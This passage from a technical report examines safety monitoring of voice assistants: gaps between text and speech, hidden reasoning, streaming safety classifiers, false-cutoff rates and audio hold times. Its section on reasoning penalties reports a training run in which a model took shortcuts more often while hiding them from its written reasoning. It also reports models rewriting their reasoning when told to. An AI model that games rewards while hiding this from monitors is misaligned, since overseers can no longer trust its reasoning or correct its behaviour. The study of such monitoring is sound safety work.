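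Asking the model to reason can widen the gap. On 1,000 recorded questions from another benchmark, Step-Audio 2 mini had a gap of 8 percentage points when asked for short answers and 19 when asked to explain its reasoning.

The last column comes closer to testing whether the text and speech agree, and at first it is only three to four points below the text written while speaking. But the gap widened when the researchers trained Step-Audio 2 mini to write better answers while speaking. On Spoken-MQA, its text accuracy rose from 32% to 59%, while its speech accuracy rose only from 29% to 36%. So for at least 23% of the questions, the text was correct but the transcribed speech was marked wrong. In a variant that also applied the text training to the audio vocabulary, 61% of the written answers were correct, but only 11% of the spoken ones were.

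The experiment didn't involve harmful requests, and recognition errors may account for some of the wrong answers. It still suggests a risk for safety training. A developer could teach such a model to write safe replies, score the text, and conclude that the training had worked even though the speech had changed much less.

Other studies have found weaker performance in speech. *Stream RAG* (2025), a study of voice assistants that use search tools, reports lower accuracy for spoken answers than for written ones across three models. *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem* (2026) had pairs of models carry out tasks by talking to each other. In one task, the text model Qwen3-8B disclosed 74% of its reasons to its partner, while the full-duplex speech models disclosed between 34% and 47%. Two of those speech models are built on Qwen3-8B, so a speech model may not keep the behaviour of its base text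 model.

### What a transcript leaves out

Even an accurate transcript contains only the words. *Quantifying the Generation Modality Gap in Speech-Text Language Models* (Chou, 2026) used transcripts to measure whether generated speech made sense, but needed separate measures for emotion, sound quality and whether the voice stayed the same. GPT-4o needed a separate voice classifier for the same reason.

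Li and colleagues' results show that wording reveals little about tone. They scored the empathy of the written replies, then used a separate classifier to judge whether the voice expressed a suitable emotion. When the user's words made the emotion clear, MiniCPM-o 2.6 ranked third of the twelve models for wording but seventh for voice, while Freeze-Omni ranked ninth for wording and fourth for voice. The emotion classifier makes mistakes, but a reviewer who read only the text would have had no reason to suspect that the voice rankings were different.

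Timing can also change the meaning. A "yes" after a long pause may sound reluctant, and a "yes" spoken over someone's question may sound like an answer to it. Timestamps preserve some of this information if they are accurate and the software doesn't remove the overlap when it arranges the words into messages.

### A speech model with no text

Some speech models don't produce any text. *GSLM2* (Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues, 2026) presents a research model that learned language from recordings alone. An encoder converts speech into six parallel streams of codes, with 256 possible codes in each stream, and the model learns to predict the next codes from the earlier ones. The codes capture sounds and patterns of language but don't spell words, so a person can't read them and an ordinary text classifier can't process them.

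Higuchi and colleagues had to turn the speech model's codes into sound and transcribe the sound with a speech recogniser before language models could score the transcript for fluency and quality. They acknowledge that this procedure can mix the speech model's errors with those of the synthesiser and the recogniser.

A safety team couldn't search the model's raw output for a phrase either, and a word filter would have to wait for sound. A developer could train a classifier on the codes, which might make an early check possible again. But when the classifier blocked a reply, a reviewer would still need a transcript or a recording to tell whether the block was right.

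Until now, developers have also had reason to keep text because it makes speech models better. Earlier models trained only on speech needed up to 10,000 times as much data as a text model to reach similar language ability. GSLM2 reduced this to about 100 times and outperformed several models trained on both speech and text in standard tests of vocabulary, grammar and story endings. It is still far from a finished assistant, since it continues recordings rather than answering users and doesn't explicitly model the rhythm and melody of speech. But if speech-only models keep improving, oversight may eventually be developers' only reason to keep a text channel.

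A rule that every assistant must produce text would also exclude models that learn from speech alone. Those models could serve languages that have no written form.

### GPT-Live's provisional and final transcripts

GPT-Live produces text, but a server must first sort the overlapping speech into separate messages. Uberti and Malkani explain that the server infers who has the floor from partial transcripts and timing, and finalizes a message once the speaker has held the floor long enough for the attribution to be reliable.

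The system therefore keeps two versions of the conversation. It shows the provisional version on screen and uses the authoritative record for logging, which requires a final transcript.

Safety systems that work on separate turns can check either the provisional text or the final text. Uberti and Malkani don't specify which one OpenAI's live checks use. A check on the provisional text can act sooner, but the server may later change the words or assign them to the other speaker. Suppose a caller reads out a threatening message they received, and the server briefly attributes it to the assistant. A filter might then interrupt the assistant for something it never said. A check on the final text would make fewer such mistakes, but it might run after the caller had heard the whole sentence.

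It therefore makes sense to use provisional text for decisions about playback and the final record for decisions about a user's account, where a few seconds rarely matter. Developers should also save the provisional text as it stood when the filter fired so that false cutoffs can be investigated, because the final record may no longer contain the words that caused them.

The final record is still an edited account of the conversation. If the assistant says "mm-hmm" or "okay" while the user is talking, the server may not give it a separate message. The server also tries to keep the assistant's response coherent on the screen when the user speaks during it. These choices make the conversation easier to read, but they can remove important details. If a caller says they are going to stop taking their medicine and the assistant says "okay" over the end of the sentence, the caller may hear approval.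 A reviewer may find no sign of that "okay" in the messages and would need the recording or the original timed fragments.

### Reasoning that the listener never hears

Some speech models also write reasoning that they don't speak. *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI research from March 2025, showed that a second model could detect cheating on programming tasks by reading a text model's reasoning, and that this could be far more effective than looking only at its actions and outputs. A voice assistant's reasoning can also give an early warning, but in some designs it is a particularly poor substitute for a plan.

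Given a spoken question, DiffuSpeech generates written reasoning and a spoken reply in a single process. It starts with blank positions for both, fills in the positions with the highest-confidence predictions, and repeats this until none are blank. Parts of the reply may therefore exist before the reasoning is complete.

DiffuSpeech's text and speech also differ in content. The text contains the model's reasoning, which averages 78 words in the training data. The spoken reply averages 102 words in the same data and exists only as audio codes, so a filter that checked all the text would still miss it. To check the reply, a developer would have to convert the codes into sound and transcribe it. The developer could do this before playback, because the model finishes the whole reply in one process, but the listener would have to wait.

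The reasoning seems to improve the answers. DiffuSpeech answered an average of 50.6% of questions correctly in speech, compared with 45.1% for Moshi, and Lou and colleagues found that the reasoning contributed to the gain. This is evidence that the reasoning influences the speech, but showing that the speech follows the reasoning would require much stronger evidence.

*Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud* (Ao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) deals with a different problem, the silence while a model reasons. In its Thinker-Talker system, the Thinker reasons in hidden text while a smaller language model writes short remarks about the Thinker's progress, which the Talker voices. If a remark finishes before the Thinker does, the system generates another. When the reasoning is complete, the system cancels any remarks it hasn't synthesised yet, lets the current one finish and then gives the answer.

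A filter that reads the Thinker's reasoning would miss the first remark, because the smaller model generates it from the user's question before the reasoning has begun. Later remarks draw on the reasoning but don't repeat it. The filter therefore has to check the smaller model's text as well as the final answer. Even an early remark that seems like harmless filler, such as "yes, we can work that out", could be a mistake if the user has asked for something dangerous.

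The system adds the spoken remarks to the Thinker's context so that the final answer is consistent with what the user has already heard, but this could make a bad remark harder to correct. The system must remove a blocked remark from the context, like any other blocked sentence. If the user has already heard a bad remark, the context needs to record that, and the Thinker should be allowed to contradict it.

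### Why penalties on reasoning can hide a problem

If developers train a model not to mention alarming behaviour in its reasoning, the model may stop mentioning the behaviour but carry on with it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example from Google, a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. By the end, the model used 61% fewer terms associated with such shortcuts, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them had risen from 11.2% to 36.4%.

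Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves increased by 26%, so the model was probably not taking fewer of them. In a comparable run after Google removed the penalty on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. That run was small and didn't lead to a production model, but the comparison makes the penalty the most likely reason the model had mentioned shortcuts less often.

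This result applies to voice assistants that reason in text, although Google wasn't testing speech. If a developer penalises an assistant whenever its reasoning mentions keeping a lonely user on the call, the assistant might stop writing about that aim but still speak in ways that make the user reluctant to hang up. A monitor that relied on the reasoning would then show an improvement. Some newer models can also alter their reasoning when told to. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that GPT-6 Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of OpenAI's tests, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

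The objection is weaker for a text plan, because the voice needs the plan to speak. If training removes a dangerous dose from the text that a Thinker passes to its Talker, the Talker no longer has the dose to read out. The model could still learn to express the same advice in words that the classifier accepts, but those words would be in both the plan and the speech, so a better classifier or a human reviewer could find them. By contrast, a motive that a model leaves out of its reasoning may not appear in any text.

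The plan has this advantage only if the voice has no other source for what it expresses. In Ao and colleagues' system, the Talker receives the Thinker's internal representations along with the text, so information can reach the voice without appearing in the words. Qwen3-Omni's developers removed that connection, although its Talker still receives features of the user's audio. In models that alternate between text and audio, the new audio also depends on the earlier audio. Tan and colleagues found no sign of hidden information in such a model, but their training improved its text much more than its speech.

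Developers can therefore penalise harmful wording in a plan with less risk of hiding the problem, as long as they retest the speech after training. Google avoids penalising what the model writes in its unspoken reasoning.

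## Judging a reply before it is complete

Suppose a caller asks about sleeping tablets and the assistant answers, "Taking the whole packet at once will help you sleep, according to a myth that has killed people." The caller hears dangerous advice up to the comma, and then the last words turn it into a warning. A classifier that reads the whole sentence can easily allow it, but a streaming classifier that has to decide at the comma will probably stop it.

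A reply can turn from harmless to harmful partway through. *From Judgment to Interference* (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reply that calls poaching illegal and damaging to local communities, and then, after a "however", explains how to do it. A classifier should not stop the reply during the first half. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes two common faults of streaming classifiers to their not seeing the rest of the reply: they block sensitive but harmless replies, and they are less reliable against jailbreaks, which are requests written to get around a model's safety training.

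### Why whole-reply classifiers fail on fragments

Developers usually train a safety classifier on complete replies, each with one label. The classifier never sees a half-finished reply in training, so it treats any fragment as a whole reply. To measure the effect, Li and colleagues trained several ordinary classifiers on complete replies. They then tested each classifier once on the complete reply and once by having it reread the reply so far after every new token. They scored both tests by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for harmful and harmless replies.

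| Classifier | Complete replies | Growing fragments |
|---|---|---|
| ModernBERT, 0.4 billion parameters | 96.4% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 95.7% | 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 98.2% | 87.8% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 92.8% | 78.6% |

Most of the loss came from false alarms. On fragments, the largest classifier still caught 98% of the harmful replies, but it also flagged 37% of the harmless ones. Each new fragment gives the classifier another chance to flag a harmless reply. The researchers had tuned the number of flagged tokens needed to stop a reply, from one to ten, but many false alarms remained. A developer who runs an ordinary chat classifier on a growing transcript should expect many false cutoffs.

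The developer also has to choose when to call the classifier. Calling it after every token allows the fastest reaction but provides the least context. Calling it at the end of each sentence provides a complete thought but delays the check until the sentence ends. Calling it once, at the end of the reply, provides all the context, but by then the listener has heard most of the reply unless the system has held it back. In the tests of *SentGuard*, a classifier that works phrase by phrase, the average reply had 160 tokens in 16 phrases, so checking it would take 160 calls if done after every token, 16 if done after every phrase, and one if done at the end.

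Checking a reply frequently with an ordinary classifier takes a lot of computation, because the classifier has to reread the reply from the beginning each time. Classifiers designed for streaming can keep their earlier calculations and process each token only once.

### Marking where the harm begins

To train a classifier on fragments, researchers need labels that show which part of a reply is harmful. Li and colleagues built FineHarm, a collection of 29,000 requests and replies with a label on every word. They had a language model label each sentence, then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in the harmful sentences as harmful and left words such as prepositions unmarked. The method is crude because a harmful sentence also contains harmless nouns. The researchers first tried two subtler methods, but neither produced reasonable labels.

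They used this data to train the Streaming Content Monitor, which scores every token as it arrives. During training, a second scorer judged the whole reply, and a penalty applied when the two scorers disagreed. A harmful reply had to contain at least one harmful token. This taught the token scorer something about how replies tend to continue. The researchers removed the second scorer after training because it was no longer needed.

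The monitor stops a reply once it has flagged *k* tokens. Raising *k* from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 84% to 98% but reduced recall from about 99% to 91%. The count never resets, so a long harmless reply has more chances to reach the limit than a short one.

The 7-billion-parameter monitor had a macro F1 of 97.5%, compared with 78.6% for the ordinary classifier of the same size on fragments. The monitor wrongly flagged 2.3% of harmless replies and stopped harmful ones after an average of 18% of their tokens.

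Even 18% of a reply can be a lot of speech. The harmful replies in FineHarm average about 415 words, so 18% is about 75 words, or half a minute at an ordinary speaking pace.

The monitor's accuracy also depends on familiar data. Its test replies came from the same collection as its training replies. *PGuard* (2026), a study from Alibaba, tested the monitor on eight collections and found an average F1 of 78%. The F1 was 97% on FineHarm, but 65% on S-Eval and 59% on XSTest, which contains many safe replies that share words with unsafe requests.

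Qwen3Guard-Stream, also from Alibaba, looks for the first token at which a reply becomes unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) explains how the developers found that token in replies they already knew to be unsafe or controversial. They cut each reply after every token and had several language models continue each fragment. A token became a candidate if at least 85% of the continued replies were unsafe or controversial. But a model may write something harmful after almost any opening, so a high share doesn't prove that the fragment itself is harmful. The developers also had another large model judge the fragment alone, without guessing what came next. The first token to pass both tests marked the start of the harm. Earlier tokens counted as safe, and later ones received the label of the whole reply.

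Qwen3Guard-Stream flags a reply when it classifies two tokens in a row as unsafe or controversial, so that a single odd token doesn't stop the reply. The model's F1 averages about two points lower than that of the version that reads complete replies. The developers had people mark the first unsafe sentence in 813 replies, and in 86% of them the first flag fell within that sentence.

A different test suggests that both classifiers react too early. In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark the harmful words in 300 replies. The Streaming Content Monitor and Qwen3Guard-Stream both tended to flag a reply before the first marked word, which the researchers attribute to a reliance on keywords. An early flag spares the listener from hearing the harmful words if the reply does become harmful, but a classifier that reacts to "whole packet" would also stop the warning about sleeping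 tablets.

Fang and colleagues proposed a classifier that needs no labels on individual tokens, and its flags came closer to the marked words. In *PGuard*'s tests, however, it wrongly flagged 58% of the safe XSTest replies. The *PGuard* team had to choose the classifier's settings themselves, so it may do better with different ones. Still, flagging harmful replies at the right point doesn't show that a classifier will avoid flagging safe ones.

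### Predicting where a reply is heading

*Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) presents StreamGuard, which estimates how harmful an unfinished reply is likely to become. If an assistant begins to list the steps for building a bomb, a classifier that looks for harm already present should pass the first few words, because they contain nothing dangerous.

To label a fragment, the researchers had four language models write four continuations each. The whole-reply version of Qwen3Guard scored each of the 16 completed replies from 0 to 1, and the fragment's label was the average:

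*risk = (score 1 + score 2 + … + score 16) / 16*

If 12 continuations scored 1 and the other four scored 0, the fragment's risk would be 0.75. An opening such as "The" gets a low score even if the original reply became harmful, because most continuations of it are harmless. The complete reply keeps its original label. StreamGuard uses the same decision rule as Qwen3Guard-Stream, two flagged tokens in a row.

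How StreamGuard combines its 16 scores affects how readily it flags replies. Using the average, it flagged 92.6% of harmful replies by the end of the first unsafe sentence, with a false alarm rate of 4.5% on XSTest. Using the highest score raised these figures to 95.1% and 6.8%, while using the lowest reduced them to 82.5% and 4.1%.

This method can stop an assistant for something it would not have said. The predictions reflect the models that wrote the continuations, and a better-behaved assistant might have refused after the same opening. A developer could reduce this problem by sampling continuations from the assistant itself. Prediction is most attractive when speech is generated just before it is played, because a classifier that flags harmful words only after they are generated will then often react after the listener has heard them.

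### Waiting for the end of a phrase

*SentGuard* instead deals with missing context by waiting for a little more of it. It calls the units it judges sentences, but they also end at commas and average only about 10 tokens, so "phrases" is a better description.

The training dataset, StreamSafe, contains about 62,000 complete and partial conversations. For each harmful reply, the developers identified the earliest sentence with evidence of harm. They labelled fragments that ended before that sentence as safe and fragments that included it as unsafe, and most of the fragments they used ended close to it. For each safe reply, they used one early fragment and the complete text. The classifier was therefore trained on harmless openings of both safe and harmful replies.

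At the end of each phrase, SentGuard uses the user's request and the reply so far to label the reply "safe", "uncertain" or "unsafe". In the main tests, "uncertain" counted as unsafe. On average across five test collections, SentGuard detected 90.5% of harmful replies within two phrases and flagged 7.41% of safe replies at some point. Two phrases contain about 15 words, which take about six seconds to say.

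Much of the speed came from training on fragments of replies. On one collection, WildGuardTest, the final version detected 89% of harmful replies within two phrases, compared with 61% for a version trained only on complete replies.

### Comparing how early the methods react

The studies measure timing in different ways, and each measure can make a classifier look better than it is.

| Measure | What it counts | What it can hide |
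|---|---|---|
| Share of the reply read | The percentage of tokens generated before the first flag | A small share of a long reply can be many seconds of speech |
| Detection within *K* phrases | The share of harmful replies flagged by phrase *K* | The flag may come before any harm, or long after it |
| Mean first detection | The average number of the phrase where the first flag occurs | It excludes harmful replies that the classifier missed |
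| On time, late or missed | Whether the first flag comes by the end of the first unsafe sentence | A flag long before the harm still counts as on time |
| Streaming false-positive rate | The share of safe replies flagged at any point | How often the same user is interrupted |

None of these measures exposure, so a developer has to measure that separately.

Qwen3Guard-Stream can serve as a common reference because researchers have compared each of the other three methods with it. The figures below are for its 8-billion-parameter version, with controversial content counted as unsafe.

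| Test | Method tested | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor: average F1, eight collections | 78% | 83% |
| StreamGuard: average F1, six collections | 82% | 80% |
| StreamGuard: harmful replies flagged on time | 92.6% | 89.9% |
| StreamGuard: harmful replies missed | 4.9% | 7.9% |
| SentGuard: harmful replies flagged within two phrases, five collections | 90.5% | 69.6% |
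| SentGuard: safe replies flagged, same collections | 7.4% | 9.3% |

StreamGuard's advantage is small, and the researchers who reported it also built the system. The timing test also provides little evidence about replies that turn harmful halfway through, because in 91% of the 813 replies that Kavumba and colleagues used from the Qwen3Guard project, the first unsafe sentence is the opening one. Every reply in the test is harmful, so a classifier that flagged everything at the first word would be counted as on time for 100% of them.

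SentGuard's lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream is larger, but it varies by collection. On WildGuardTest, Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged only 34% of harmful replies by the end of the first phrase, 53% within two and 67% within six. When it detected harm, it took 13 phrases on average. A voice assistant that relied on it for such replies would often finish speaking before the harm was flagged.

SentGuard flagged 83% of the same replies within the first phrase. Ten tokens rarely contain much harm, so it was probably relying partly on the user's request. This is reasonable, since a voice assistant also has the request before it speaks, and SentGuard flagged only 4.5% of the safe replies in that collection. It was slower on its own collection, StreamSafe, where the replies include written reasoning, flagging 55% of harmful replies within the first phrase and 90% within two.

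### What changes in speech

The researchers tested all four methods on written text, and *SentGuard* leaves audio to future work. Kang and colleagues did test AudioGuard's transcript classifier on recorded speech, but only on complete clips.

The methods should transfer best to a text plan, which is clean text much like their training data. But spoken replies are usually much shorter than written ones, which makes the Streaming Content Monitor's published average hard to apply. In a 40-word answer, the monitor would react after seven words if it needs 18% of any reply, but would not react before the end if it needs about 75 words of evidence. The average is consistent with both, so a developer has to test the classifier on replies of the length the product will speak.

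Fillers also take up the early part of a reply. In "Sure, okay, so, let me think," SentGuard would count four phrases with no content. A classifier that scores excellently at detecting harm within the first four phrases of written replies could therefore still react too late in conversation. Developers should count phrases from the first harmful word instead of the first word of the reply.

SentGuard needs punctuation to divide a reply, but some transcripts from speech recognisers have none. It can also split a number at the decimal point, so it may judge "take 2." before it receives "5 milligrams". For speech, it would be safer to divide the text at pauses or after a fixed number of words, and to retrain the classifier on text divided the same way.

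Recognition errors can defeat the rule that requires two flagged tokens in a row, because a rare word often consists of several tokens and one misheard word can supply both. If the transcript can still change, a streaming classifier also has to reconsider words it has already judged. The written tests include no such changes.

Accuracy also varies by language, especially for small models. On written replies, the largest Qwen3Guard-Stream had an F1 of 77% in English and averaged 74% across eight less common test languages. The smallest version, which would need the least compute to run beside a live call, scored 76% in English and averaged 69% across those eight. These scores don't include speech recognition errors, which are likely to be more frequent in languages with less training data.

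### False cutoffs over a whole call

A false-alarm rate of 7.41% per reply may sound tolerable, but a call contains many replies. If each safe reply has the same independent chance *p* of triggering a false alarm, the chance of at least one during a call with *n* replies is:

*1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

With *p* at 7.41% and 20 replies per call, a system that stopped speaking at every flag would make at least one false cutoff in about 79% of calls, and the average call would contain about one and a half. To keep the share of affected calls below 1%, *p* would have to be about 0.05%, or one reply in 2,000.

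False-alarm rates in everyday use should be much lower than SentGuard's benchmark figure, because researchers deliberately choose difficult safe replies for safety tests, such as refusals of dangerous requests or harmless answers that contain alarming words. Most conversations are about other things. *PGuard* measured false alarms on two collections of more ordinary text: Alpaca's everyday instructions and answers, and WildChat's real chatbot conversations. The table applies the same calculation to those rates.

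| Classifier and test replies | Safe replies flagged | 20-reply calls with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| SentGuard, five safety collections | 7.41% | 79% |
| Streaming Content Monitor, WildChat | 9.06% | 85% |
| Streaming Content Monitor, Alpaca | 1.48% | 26% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, WildChat | 1.94% | 32% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, Alpaca | 0.12% | 2.4% |

Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 9.3% of safe replies in SentGuard's tests, about five times its rate on WildChat and almost 80 times its rate on Alpaca. The rate was higher on WildChat than on Alpaca because WildChat's real users ask about more sensitive matters than Alpaca's sample instructions do, and some WildChat replies that the researchers treated as harmless may deserve a flag. A voice product's rate will depend on its callers, so published figures can't replace a measurement on its own conversations.

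Real false alarms cluster in conversations about subjects such as medicine, crime or sex, so they aren't independent. Clustering lowers the share of calls with at least one false cutoff, but the affected callers are interrupted more often. A nurse who asks about overdoses could be interrupted several times in one call, while most other callers never notice the filter. Developers should therefore report the false-alarm rate for sensitive but legitimate calls separately.

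Measuring a false-alarm rate as low as 0.05% takes a lot of data. A developer who tests 6,000 independent safe replies and finds no false alarms can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.05%. StreamSafe's test set has only 683 safe replies, so a single false alarm would be a rate of 0.15%.

### Setting thresholds by severity

A developer can reduce false cutoffs by raising the threshold, the score at which the filter stops the speech, but the filter will then miss more harm. The right balance depends on the kind of harm. Suppose that letting a harmful passage continue is *r* times as bad as a false cutoff, and that *p* is the probability that the passage is harmful. Stopping is then the better choice when:

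*p > 1 / (1 + r)*

If letting a harmful reply continue is 99 times as bad as stopping a harmless one, as it might be for instructions on suicide, the filter should stop the reply once the probability of harm reaches 1%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it should stop at 50%. For a mildly rude remark, where the interruption may do more damage than the words, the threshold should be above 50%.

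The rule works only if the scores are accurate probabilities, meaning that about one in five passages with a score of 0.2 should be harmful. A classifier trained on data in which half the replies are harmful will usually overestimate the risk in ordinary conversation, so developers need to adjust its scores using their own traffic.

*PGuard* scores each category of harm from the internal representations of the language model that writes the reply, and gives each category its own threshold. The developer can also choose whether a flag is reported, interrupts the reply or steers it. The method requires access to the model's internals, which developers who rent a speech model usually don't have, but they can still set thresholds by category on a separate text classifier. False alarms add up across categories, so the 0.05% target has to apply to their total.

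Qwen3Guard-Stream has a strict mode, which treats controversial content as unsafe, and a loose mode, which treats it as safe. The better mode depends on the rules the product follows. On Chinese replies about sensitive political topics, the largest version had an F1 of 91% in strict mode and 71% in loose mode. On user requests from ToxicChat, a collection with more permissive labels, loose mode did better, with an F1 of 80% against 75% for strict mode.

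Strict mode flags everything that loose mode does, so loose mode should also produce fewer false alarms. Yet in Kavumba and colleagues' XSTest results, loose mode flagged 5.4% of safe replies and strict mode flagged 4.6%. At least one of these figures must be wrong or calculated differently, which is another reason for developers to measure a setting before relying on it.

Developers can also require more evidence before the filter acts. For the Streaming Content Monitor, Li and colleagues suggest a small *k* for children's products and a larger one for customer service, where false interruptions are a greater concern. *Sanitize Your Responses* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a moving window to detect leaks of private information, and interrupts when the average harm score over the last few tokens exceeds a threshold. Because old scores drop out of the window, a long harmless reply doesn't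 gradually accumulate enough mistaken flags to stop it, as it can with a running count. Waiting for more evidence delays the interruption, though, and ten more tokens take about three seconds to say.

### A second check before cutting

A slower classifier can review a fast one's flags before the system interrupts. *PGuard* tested this with a fast monitor on every reply and a separate model that reasoned about the flagged ones. On Alpaca, the fast monitor flagged 0.215% of replies, and the second check reduced this to 0.056%, or 16 replies. For a call with 20 replies, this would reduce the chance of a false cutoff from 4.2% to 1.1%, close to the 1% target. The slow model reviewed only about one reply in 500, so the system could use a much larger model than it could run on every reply.

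The second check can't find harm that the first one missed. In *PGuard*'s test on jailbreaks, adding the second check raised the average score from 95.2% to 96.7%, and the whole gain came from removing false alarms. A developer who adds a second check should therefore make the first one more sensitive than if it ran alone, and let the second remove the extra false alarms.

In a live conversation, the second check may also have more text to read, because the assistant keeps generating while the check runs. In the answer about sleeping tablets, the fast classifier might flag "Taking the whole packet at once will help you sleep". By the time the slower model reads the reply, the assistant may have added "according to a myth that has killed people", so the slower model can let the sentence continue.

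If the audio keeps playing during the second check, the listener hears more of any reply that is harmful. That may be acceptable for an insult or a doubtful political claim, but the audio should stop at the first flag for instructions on suicide or making a weapon.

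## How long to hold audio before playing it

Radio and television stations have long delayed live broadcasts so that they can check speech before it airs. In 1952, a radio station in Allentown, Pennsylvania, aired telephone calls through a tape machine that played them back six seconds later. The delay was partly a way around American rules that barred live telephone calls but allowed taped ones. It also gave the host time to remove a swear word before it aired. Stations now use software to delay broadcasts by anywhere from a few seconds to about half a minute.

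When an operator cuts unwanted words, the broadcast skips past them and uses up its delay. Digital machines from the late 1970s rebuilt the full delay in a minute or so by slightly lengthening the pauses in later speech.

A broadcaster can hold audio for six seconds because the audience doesn't reply. The host and the caller hear each other immediately, and only the people listening at home are six seconds behind. With a voice assistant, the listener is also the other speaker, so the same hold adds six seconds of silence after every question.

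### How long a gap people accept

People leave short gaps between turns. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) compared ten languages and found an average gap of 208 milliseconds between a yes-or-no question and its answer. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* gives the range as 7 milliseconds in Japanese to 469 in Danish. A later comparison of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average of 59 milliseconds between turns.

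The gaps between turns in conversation are shorter than the time a person needs to prepare a word. In *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, Levinson and Torreira (2015) estimate that time at 600 milliseconds or more and conclude that people plan their answer while the other person is still talking. A filter can save time this way only if the assistant also prepares its reply early.

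Listeners can also read meaning into a long gap. Levinson and Torreira report that gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to come before unwelcome answers, such as refusals. In one recorded phone call, a man asks whether someone will be in the office on Monday, hears two seconds of silence, and answers his own question with "Probably not." If a bank's assistant pauses for two seconds before confirming a payment, the caller may briefly assume it failed. People may read less into a pause when they know they are talking to a machine, but developers shouldn't count on it.

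Current voice systems already respond more slowly than people, so they have little time to hold audio. In *Decode Before You Hear*, Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured four full-duplex research models and found that decoding alone, without speech synthesis, delayed the start of a reply by 0.4 to 1.1 seconds on average. Their faster method cut this to between 0.07 and 0.24 seconds.

| Conversation | Time before the reply starts |
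|---|---|
| Two people, average of ten languages | 0.21 s |
| GPT-4o in Advanced Voice Mode (2024) | 0.32 s on average |
| GPT-Live (2026) | Under 1 s, with no exact figure published |
| Qwen3.8-Omni (2026) | 0.98 s, measured over a network |
| A chain of three models on one computer (2025) | 1.5 s on average |

The last row comes from a user study, *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti and colleagues, 2025). In virtual reality, 54 people talked to nine computer-controlled characters while doing tasks such as returning a shirt to a shop. Some characters answered after 1.5 seconds, as fast as the system could, and the researchers delayed others to 4 or 6.5 seconds.

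When the character gave no signal that it was thinking, participants rated its speed lower with each increase in delay. At 6.5 seconds, they also found the characters less competent and the conversations less engaging than at 1.5 seconds, and they were less willing to talk to the characters again. Of the 54 participants, 31 chose a character that had answered in 1.5 seconds as their favourite, and 33 chose one that had taken 6.5 seconds as their least favourite.

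Maslych and colleagues recommend keeping delays below four seconds. They tested only three delays, so the study can't identify the point at which a delay becomes too long. At four seconds, only the ratings of speed were significantly worse than at 1.5 seconds. The study also can't show how an extra half second affects an assistant that normally answers in half a second, because even its fastest characters took longer than that to answer.

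Older guidelines for computer interfaces, summarised in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), give a similar range. Under these guidelines, a delay of up to about one second preserves the user's flow of thought, while a pause of about four seconds can break it. The limits depend on the task, the user's expectations, and whether the system explains the delay.

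In casual conversation, a reasonable working limit for the whole gap before the assistant speaks is therefore about one second. Four seconds is too long unless the assistant explains the wait. An assistant that takes half a second to start speaking can hold the audio for about another half second.

### Where the delay comes from

The decision delay is the time from when a system starts generating a passage to when the player can act on the filter's decision. It has four main parts: waiting for text, waiting for enough context, running the classifier, and sending data over the network.

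A filter that reads a text plan gets its text almost immediately, but one that depends on a speech recogniser may wait for seconds, mostly because the recogniser needs a stretch of audio before it starts. The *VibeVoice-ASR-Streaming Technical Report* (2026) describes a recogniser that takes 146 to 208 milliseconds to decode a two-second chunk. A word at the start of the chunk therefore waits about two seconds for the chunk to fill and another fifth of a second for decoding. The chunk fills sooner if the assistant generates speech faster than it plays it.

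Transcribing speech more accurately adds to the wait. When the same recogniser processed 0.27 seconds of the next chunk before finalising its text, its error rate fell by 1.27 percentage points on average. Another 0.27 seconds reduced it by a further 1.24 points.

The longest part of the delay is often the wait for enough context to classify the speech. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* describes output checks that run on the transcript every 100 characters by default, and once more at the end. A hundred characters is about 17 English words, or nearly seven seconds of speech. Checking more often shortens the wait, but the classifier then makes more mistakes because it has shorter fragments to work from.

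The classifier takes anywhere from a few milliseconds for a small text model to more than a second for some audio models. AudioGuard, for example, took 1.4 seconds per clip. For lightweight checks on GPT-Live's transcripts, OpenAI suggests a small language model set to do little reasoning.

If the classifier runs on a different server, the text has to travel there and the verdict back. While testing GPT-Live, Uberti and Malkani found that sending a session to a distant data centre could add delay at several points. They also found that a supporting component reached its limit earlier than they had predicted from load tests, so requests piled up and delays grew, which could also happen with a filter.

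Developers should set the hold to cover slow checks, not just average ones. If a check takes 0.6 seconds on average but 1.5 seconds one time in twenty, a hold that allows 0.6 seconds will be too short for many checks.

### Calculating exposure

Look-ahead and a hold can each cover part of the decision delay. Exposure is whatever they leave uncovered:

*exposure = max(0, decision delay − look-ahead − hold)*

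All times are in seconds. The look-ahead here is the time between the start of generating the passage and the moment it would play without a hold. Multiplying the exposure by the speaking rate converts it to words. If the result is longer than the passage, the listener hears the whole passage and part of what follows. The formula covers only harm the filter catches, since a passage the filter misses will play in full after any hold.

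Suppose an assistant starts to say a disallowed sentence of ten words. At 2.5 words per second, the sentence lasts four seconds. The filter checks the sentence once it is complete, which takes 0.6 seconds.

If the system generates audio at three times playback speed, it needs 1.33 seconds to generate the sentence. The check brings the decision delay to 1.93 seconds. The first sentence of a reply has no look-ahead, so without a hold the listener hears 1.93 seconds of it, or about five words, before the decision.

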